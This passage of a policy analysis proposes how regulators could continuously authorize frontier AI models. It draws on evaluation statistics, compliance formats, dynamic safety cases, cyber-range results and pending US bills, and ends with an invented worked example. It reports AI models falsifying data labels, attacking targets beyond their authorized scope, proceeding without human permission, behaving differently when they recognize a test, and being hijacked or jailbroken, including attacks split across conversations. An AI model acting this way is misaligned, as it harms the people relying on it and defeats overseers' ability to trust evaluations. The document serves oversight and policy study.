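The last row needs more than 5,000 times as many trials as OpenAI's replay had tasks. This hardly matters for small mistakes, but even one failure a day could be too many if the model is helping someone make a biological weapon.

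Trials are also rarely as independent as the formula assumes. OpenAI reports that Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times and that Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. The second result bounds the falsification rate at 0.015% for that task with that explanation, and more runs would not bound the rate on other tasks. Suppose a developer's 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the model always handles a given scenario the same way. The developer then effectively has 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10%.

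Misuse adds another difficulty because attackers can try again, so the success rate for a single attempt would make the risk look much smaller than it is. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in content the model reads. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, down from 27% for Sol.

Even the score can depend on how someone decides to count answers. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, with an expert baseline of 80% as the warning level. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many questions. If every refusal counts as correct, the score is 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a refusal may hide knowledge, and it treats the model as highly capable in biology. A program can calculate both scores, but a person has to decide which one to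 compare with the threshold.

### Judgments about what the tests mean

The thresholds are judgments. In one of the card's newer biology tests, the model predicts how small changes affect the function of a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40, and the warning level is 0.60. OpenAI based this level on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary and difficult to set. A program can confirm that the score is below the warning level, but it can't determine whether predictions about a harmless protein are a good stand-in for the skills needed to design a dangerous pathogen.

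A risk judgment can also change when no score has crossed a threshold. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A system that monitored only scores and thresholds would not have detected this change.

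A single result often contains all three kinds of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test with very hard security problems and a tempting target outside the assigned task. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. It is a fact that the test ran on Astra without production safeguards, and the 0% is a measurement. Any claim that Astra would respect such limits elsewhere is a judgment, and OpenAI warns in the system card that the result doesn't establish this, because the test included only two tempting targets.

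Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute justified the warning. In its simulated security challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The change of wording cut the rate by a factor of 30, but even the lower rate was above the 0% from the company's test. A dashboard that displayed "0%" in green would have reported the company's result accurately but misled readers about how the model behaves in other tests.

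### Models that recognize a test

A login service treats a weak password the same way whether or not an assessor is watching. Making a cloud system look better for an assessor takes a person, such as the former manager whom prosecutors accused of hiding a platform's real condition. An AI model, however, may behave differently during a test without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

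Models often notice that they are being evaluated. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, because it had only three days for testing and awareness was high, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

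This undermines the error bounds. Suppose a model recognizes half of 3,000 tests and behaves well in those only because it recognized them. Then only the other 1,500 tests count, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it recognizes all of them, none count, and testing more often doesn't help, just as a daily check of the central login service never finds an account that exists only on one server.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they were fake, the results are weaker evidence of real-world danger. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

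In the same tests, a model called Astra acted on its own assessment of what it was allowed to do. It often asked the user for permission before certain actions, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A firewall's rules either allow a connection or don't, so an assessor never has to check how the firewall treats a missing reply.

A partial remedy is to make the test look more like ordinary work, which OpenAI tried to do by basing its replay on real past tasks. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in only 9.6% of those tasks. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the exclusion misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

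### Attempts to write AI evidence as data

The most direct attempt to apply the security format to AI is *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026), which adds 16 properties to OSCAL, NIST's data format for security controls. It addresses the EU AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems to demonstrate that they manage risks, data quality, accuracy and other matters. Some of the new properties describe a check, such as what to measure, the threshold, and whether a failure should stop the training run. Others link the check to the risk it addresses or record why someone chose that threshold. While a model trains, the accompanying software runs the checks and collects evidence such as fingerprints of the data and a list of software components. It then writes an OSCAL results file, and a repair list if any check failed.

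The first trial used a simple credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Four of the five checks passed. The fifth, on differences between age groups, failed because the ratio was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, and the software added an item to the repair list. The second trial used a ready-made model that labels 105 structures in CT scans of the body, and produced 37 results for different groups of patients.

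The credit example also shows that a passing check can leave questions unanswered. The minimum ratio of 0.80 between men and women comes from the Four-Fifths Rule, a US guideline from 1978. The new property records this source, so a reader can ask whether a US rule suits a European lender. The check passed narrowly at 0.818. But Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also give positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. They may have calculated the two figures from different parts of the data, but they don't explain the difference.

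The researchers leave language models to future work and exclude general-purpose models with systemic risk from the profile, so the trials don't cover frontier AI. They argue for OSCAL partly by claiming that FedRAMP mandates it for all cloud authorizations, but FedRAMP received no OSCAL packages in 2025 and has since written its own formats. One of the researchers founded the company that maintains the software.

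*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) turns test results into a verdict on a claim that managers are willing to stand behind. It divides the claim into a tree of objectives, risks and tests, and each test returns successes and failures. Each part of the tree has a weight and a minimum score, and the software combines the scores from the bottom up. The worked example is a fictitious Australian firm that introduces Microsoft 365 Copilot (an AI assistant for office work) and a custom agent that answers questions about company policy.

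| Risk | Tests | Score | Minimum | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak of sensitive data | Four checks on file labels, data rules, logs and unapproved AI apps | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Manipulation of the agent | Simulated attacks, runtime protection, login rules | 77% | 80% | 40% |
| Whole claim | Weighted total | 81.8% | 80% | |

The second branch failed because three of ten simulated attacks succeeded, but the firm's overall result was still "Green with Exceptions". If one more attack had succeeded, the total would have been 79.8%, below the minimum, so the color depended on a sample of ten attacks. Under these weights, if all the attacks succeeded but every other test were perfect, the total would be exactly 80%, which meets the minimum.

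Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that totals can dilute local failures. They therefore attach each failure to the result as an exception and require a repair, which helps if managers read the exceptions as well as the color. Their later system, which they tried on an AI code auditor, adds a stronger safeguard. An organization can mark a branch as mandatory, and a failure in that branch then fails the whole claim. In one of their tests, a stricter policy turned a pass with exceptions into a fail on the same evidence.

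NIST's project is the closest to ordinary security. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) describes planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (The project was renamed on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The project is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, including model weights. It does not cover whether a model's advice is dangerous.

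NIST's January outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) applies the control on least privilege to software as well as people. NIST suggests that an organization consider giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity and access to only the data and model files it needs. NIST also warns, in the control on impact analysis, that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behavior. It assumes that an organization already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system. The outline describes two uses, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, but reports no trial of either.

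NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026, finish the series in 2027, and also release the overlays as data. In late October, the January outline was still the latest document on the project's page. The volume for developers will probably matter most for frontier AI. NIST (2025) suggests that a mapping from SP 800-53 to its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models would help developers, if resources allow.

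### Should developers automate the facts first?

Supporters of automation can argue that the first group is large and neglected. The outline for predictive AI alone lists 59 controls and control enhancements. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that most teams treat compliance as paperwork separate from the code, so an auditor who asks for proof gets six-month-old evidence. The Hugging Face incident also supports this view, because software can check many of the conditions OpenAI imposed in response. OpenAI put strict controls on training and evaluations, strengthened isolation, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work met them.

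On the other hand, a company that automates the checking of facts may stop paying attention to the judgments. Lupo and colleagues cite researchers who warn that a completed checklist can obscure whether a system deserves trust in the context where it is used. The State Department's dashboard gave embassies good grades without checking their routers, and there are more opportunities for this mistake in frontier AI. A developer could show hundreds of passing results on encryption, access and logging next to one paragraph about whether its biology tests resemble the real threat, and most readers would remember the passing results.

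The supporters have the better case on what to build first, because the two kinds of work need different people. An engineer who automates a check on access to model weights would not otherwise be judging a virology test. A missing fact can also make a measurement worthless, for example if no one recorded that the test ran on the wrong version.

The critics are right about how the results are used. In the Copilot example, checks on logs and login rules earned points that offset successful attacks on the agent. Under a better rule, a failed fact check could invalidate a measurement, but a passed one would never improve it. If the required test didn't run on the released version, the result would be "inconclusive". If it did, the developer would still have to report how many trials it ran, how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, and who decided that the trials resemble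 the threat.

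## Designing a continuous authorization for a frontier AI model

A regulator could base much of a continuous authorization for AI models on the security programs, but a few of their features would do more harm than good. The table lists seven features of the programs, with a verdict on each.

| Feature of FedRAMP or the defense cATO | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine-readable record | Adopt | Outsiders need it to see which test ran on which version |
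| Failed checks treated as defects | Adopt | A defect has an owner and a due date |
| Checking frequency set by likely drift | Adapt | Models change at releases, while attackers' methods change all the time |
| Repair deadlines fixed in advance | Adapt | Nobody may know how to repair a model by a given date, but a developer can always limit its use |
| Approval of the process instead of the version | Leave for new models, adapt for small updates | A new model can differ sharply from the last one |
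| Assessors paid by the assessed company | Leave | With so few developers, a government can choose the assessors itself |
| Severity rated by the provider | Leave | A lenient rating saves the provider work |

The record can stay simple, since OSCAL's complexity put providers off. For each test, it needs to include the model's digital fingerprint, the settings, the number of trials, the result, the date and the name of whoever ran it.

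Developers already treat some failures as defects. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression tests, in which the company takes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and tries them on the new model. If an old jailbreak works again, engineers know what broke. A regulator would mainly need to add deadlines for fixes and publish the missed ones.

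FedRAMP providers check their servers every few days because people keep changing them. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until the developer replaces them, so repeating an identical test every three days mostly measures random variation. It makes sense to test the model's capabilities before each release, and to test its safeguards weekly with new attacks because people keep inventing jailbreaks.

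Approving the process instead of each release is the hardest feature of continuous authorization to judge. An official can trust a software pipeline because most releases resemble the previous one and the scanners look for known kinds of flaws. Models can change much more between releases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

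Two versions of the same model may differ too. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence that they differ. But the newer version also solved an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had solved, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

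If every edited instruction and adjusted filter needed approval, developers could reasonably object that this would recreate the queue that made people want continuous authorization. A workable compromise is to let the developer release small updates under an approved process as long as all readings stay within agreed limits, but require a signature for new weights, new tools and wider access.

The case for letting companies pay their own assessors is weaker in AI than in cloud services, where FedRAMP has too few staff to assess every provider itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Developers could still pay through a fee if the government picks the assessor. Having the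 government pick seems worth the trouble because, in the case of Microsoft's GCC High, two assessment firms reportedly told the government about their doubts only in private.

An AI regulator and a developer can agree in advance on which measurements lead to which deadlines, so that the developer can't extend its own deadlines by giving lenient ratings.

### How a reading reopens the argument

An official can't tell from a list of readings alone what to conclude if one of them changes. A safety case contains the reasoning needed to do that, but engineers normally write it before a product goes into use and revise it by hand. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers update throughout a system's life. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

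Cârlan and colleagues borrow two tools from self-driving cars. One is an argument written so that software can check whether it is consistent with the current system. The other is the safety performance indicator from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer supported. Software then follows the links upward and marks every claim that relied on it, and people decide whether the remaining argument is good enough.

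The fragment below shows the links for Heron, an invented model. It isn't in any standard format.

```yaml
claims:
  - id: top
    text: Public access gives attackers little serious help
    any-of: [inability, safeguards]

  - id: inability
    text: Heron cannot attack a hardened network unaided
    indicator: {test: hard-range, runs: 10, max-solved: 0}
    reading: {version: heron-3, solved: 10}
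    status: defeated

  - id: safeguards
    text: Safeguards block requests for such attacks
    indicator: {test: jailbreaks, attempts: 1000, max-succeeded: 20}
    reading: {version: heron-3, succeeded: 12}
    status: supported
```

The top claim needs only one of the two claims below it. Heron 3's predecessor never solved the network test, so its approval had two independent grounds. Heron 3 solves the test every time, so the top claim now depends entirely on the safeguards. A program that reported only "supported" or "defeated" for the top claim would show no change, although the approval has lost one of its two grounds. The official should therefore get an alert when any claim is defeated.

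The threshold for inability is also weaker than it looks, because ten runs without a solution show only, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is below about 26%.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a cybersecurity safety case, without a live model. They stress that the original argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks. An indicator can only reopen a claim somebody attached it to, so a danger nobody thought of will not reopen any claim.

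Later work proposes some of the measurements. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays experts to attack its safeguards and records how much effort each success takes. A quantitative model uses those records to estimate how much misuse the safeguards deter. The developer repeats the exercise during deployment to keep a running estimate of the risk. The estimate depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and how easily they give up, so changes in it are more informative than its absolute level. If nobody has repeated the exercise on a new model, the result should change to "inconclusive", as in the system by Lupo and colleagues.

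### A jump between two releases

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first model to complete "The Last Ones", its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's next tests were harder. For the hardest, Zero Energy, it spent five months designing, building and securing a network with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no weak path for models to find.

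AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the overall result, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

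Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The difference from Sol is too large to be due to chance. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what the public can do with them. The inability claim still fails because it is about the model without its safeguards.

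Suppose an official had approved OpenAI's product for a year because Sol could not solve Zero Energy. Weekly tests of Sol would have kept confirming that finding all year, even as customers moved to a model that solved the range every time. More frequent scheduled reviews reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a model can do a lot of harm in the weeks before the next review. A review before each new model would have caught the change on the first day.

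Release reviews would not be enough, because tests improve between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and AISI published its Zero Energy result on December 1. If a new test could defeat a claim about a deployed model, somebody has to run it on that model without waiting for the next version.

Whether a model solves Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the strongest models. The two Astra models would get the same pass/fail result, although the newer one needed about a third of the time. When every run of a test succeeds, the regulator should switch to a measure that still varies, such as time or cost, and order a harder test. Because a range takes five months to build, the regulator needs to start on the next one before models solve the current one.

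### What should trigger a new review

Developers' own safety frameworks already contain some triggers. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, depends on capability rather than dates. A model meets it if it can find and develop working attacks of all severity levels on many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. OpenAI concluded before Astra's release that it could not rule out this level, so its own trigger worked without Zero Energy.

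| Document | Scheduled review | Review after a change or event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | After six months of accumulated training improvements | After a fourfold increase in effective computing power |
| Anthropic's version 3, February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | A significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | None | A new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |
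| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | None fixed | An early-warning test reaches an alert threshold |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |

The EU code comes closest to a dynamic safety case. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how customers use the model, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that make earlier tests less valid. Zero Energy would fit the last example if a company had relied on an easier range.

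The weakness is that the company judges whether the grounds are reasonable. Anthropic's fourfold rule left less room for argument, because a program can compare two amounts of computing power. It could also miss a large gain from a better training method. A regulator could combine the two approaches and require a review when

- the developer changes the weights beyond an agreed limit, or adds memory, tools or much more computing time per task,
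- a reading crosses its threshold,
- a test stops distinguishing between models, or someone publishes a harder one,
- a similar model causes a serious incident, including at another company,
- the developer offers the model to a new group of users or loosens a safeguard, or
- six months have passed since the last review.

The six-month limit is a backstop against changes that none of the other triggers detect. The assessor should also be able to call a review, so that the decision doesn't rest with the developer alone.

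### Who would sign

The authorizing official must not own the system, so a developer's chief executive can't fill the role. An agency's authorizing official can authorize the agency's own use of a model, but most of the possible harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Only someone with a legal mandate from the public can reasonably accept that risk.

In the United States, the obvious place for the authorization decision is the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models. The Trump administration's current approach is already a partial precedent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate licensing bill would in effect formalize it. Without a law, however, developers can't be sure what standard they have to meet, and the public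 can't be sure that the government will apply one.

A full-time official would be better placed to authorize frontier models than the Commerce Secretary. Congress could give the power to either, but a cabinet member has little time to read test results. If five developers each made ten significant changes a year, the official would make about one decision a week, far fewer than a general who authorizes several hundred systems.

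The official would still need people to check the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, and that the agency needs the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without that staff and those tools, the official would have to either delay models for no good reason or approve them without understanding them.

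The developer should also sign a statement, perhaps one in which a named executive confirms that the record is complete and that the tests ran on the version in use. This would make a false claim easier to prosecute. The government's signature should not protect the developer from lawsuits, because the developer would then have less reason to look for problems after approval.

### Proposals in Congress

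By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | What can hold back a model | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A government order | No binding federal safety standards |
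| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval | The approval is only as good as the regulator's capacity |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and orders from the Commerce Secretary | Most measures start after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced it in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a duty to publish a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, licenses for verification organizations, and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A continuous authorization needs reviews that are triggered by change, and the report requirement provides such a trigger, though its effect depends heavily on who decides which modifications are substantial.

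*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The revision answers the complaint about state laws. Another critic's LessWrong post is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model even inside the company that built it, and a weak office could struggle to use such a large power well.

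Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would give the United States something like an ATO for models, with a decision before each release. It could reproduce the ATO's worst feature, since an AI licensing official, like a military authorizing official, would risk blame for a disaster but not for a delay. Time limits like those Congress set for defense approvals would help prevent such delays.

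The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections.

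Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft law's biggest problem. If it passed in January 2027, most of it would start around July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. By comparison, AISI's results went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in less than eight months. The draft also has only one Republican backer so far, and evaluators who work inside a company may come to see things the company's way.

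### Amodei's plan and the voluntary holds

Anthropic's chief executive published a rival outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on November 30. Amodei proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole, but rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that federal rules should mostly be a floor for the states and that following them should not protect a company from liability.

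Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. In October, before the essay appeared, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. The November outline is tougher, at least on paper.

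In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. This disagreement is mostly about how close researchers are to aligning very powerful AI. A domestic slowdown could provide enough time if they need a year or two, but no domestic approval system will be enough if they need ten.

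Anthropic has started with two voluntary holds. The first is a delay to its next training run, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, that delay is at least six weeks, and the second hold is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days.

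A wait is useful if someone uses it for testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in November, so a similar test would fit into 14 days, but building a new cyber range would take more than 90. A fixed wait is flawed in the same way as a calendar review, since it ends on a set date whatever the tests show. A better rule would end the wait when an outside tester has confirmed the readings that the approval depends on, with a minimum of 14 or 60 days.

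Companies can also end a voluntary hold when a competitor catches up. In September, ARI (2026) and other organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits under government-set standards. The White House has moved part of the way toward this by giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That resembles FedRAMP, in which the company picks its own assessor.

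### A worked example: Heron 3

The following case is invented, including all its numbers. Heron 3 is a general-purpose model that the public can use for chat and coding. A government official has approved it, and the approval depends on five indicators.

| Indicator | Threshold | Frequency | Time to reduce the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers running the approved version | All | Hourly | 4 hours |
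| Coding sessions that reach the misconduct monitor | At least 99.9% | Daily | 1 day |
| Successful jailbreaks for serious cyberattacks | At most 20 in 1,000 fresh attempts | Weekly | 3 days |
| Serious unauthorized actions in replayed tasks | At most 20 in 50,000 tasks | Monthly and before each release | 7 days |
| Median cost of solving a hard network range | At least half that of the approved version | Before each release or new tool | No release until review |

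The cost indicator replaces the old claim that Heron can't attack a hardened network. It warns if a new version is much better at such attacks.

The jailbreak threshold has to allow for chance variation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol, so a threshold of zero would be unrealistic. Heron's usual rate is 12 successes in 1,000. At that rate, chance alone pushes the count above 20 in about 1% of weeks, or about one false alarm every 20 months. If the true rate doubles to 24 in 1,000, a weekly test has about a 76% chance of detecting the change. By the formula used earlier for security checks, the average time to discovery is about six days, provided each week's attacks are a new random sample.

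Heron's developer adds a feature that lets the model remember earlier conversations. Because the weights haven't changed, the developer treats this as a small product update and releases it without a review. Four days later, the model fails its weekly jailbreak test.

| Day | What happens | State of the approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47 of 1,000 attacks succeed. Software marks the safeguards claim as defeated and alerts the developer, the assessor and the official | Frozen: repairs only |
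| 1 | Engineers rule out a fault in the test. Most of the successful attacks split a forbidden request across several conversations | Frozen |
| 2 | The developer switches off the memory feature | Frozen |
| 3 | 31 of 1,000 fresh attacks still succeed, because attackers can paste in the earlier text themselves. The developer has missed the deadline | Restricted: stricter refusals for everyone except vetted security specialists |
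| 4 | Under the stricter setting, 8 of 1,000 attacks succeed | Restricted |
| 9 | The developer adds a filter that reads a whole conversation at once. With normal refusals back on in a test copy, 9 of 1,000 attacks succeed | Restricted |
| 12 | The assessor gets 11 successes in 1,000 with its own attacks. The official reviews the argument and signs | Restored, without memory |

Under the restriction, people with harmless security questions get refusals for nine days. OpenAI already applies a more conservative setting to accounts it considers higher risk, so the mechanism exists, but here it affects nearly everyone. The refusals give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly, and they are much less disruptive than taking the whole model offline.

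The official also suspends, for six months, the developer's right to release small updates without approval. The weights had not changed, but memory was on the list of triggers, so the developer should have asked for a review. As with a cATO, the product stays in use while its owner loses the faster release process.

If the filter had failed, the official would have withdrawn Heron 3 at the next deadline, on day 17, two weeks after the restriction began. The developer would then have moved its users back to Heron 2. This fallback requires the developer to keep Heron 2 running and include it in the weekly tests, because the new attack may also work on the older model. If Heron 2 fails too, the official must choose between keeping the restriction and shutting the service down.

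Once a developer publishes its model's weights, the official can't withdraw the model, because anyone can download a copy, remove the safeguards and keep running it. The only decision that counts is therefore the one before release, and it has to be based on what the model can do without any safeguards.
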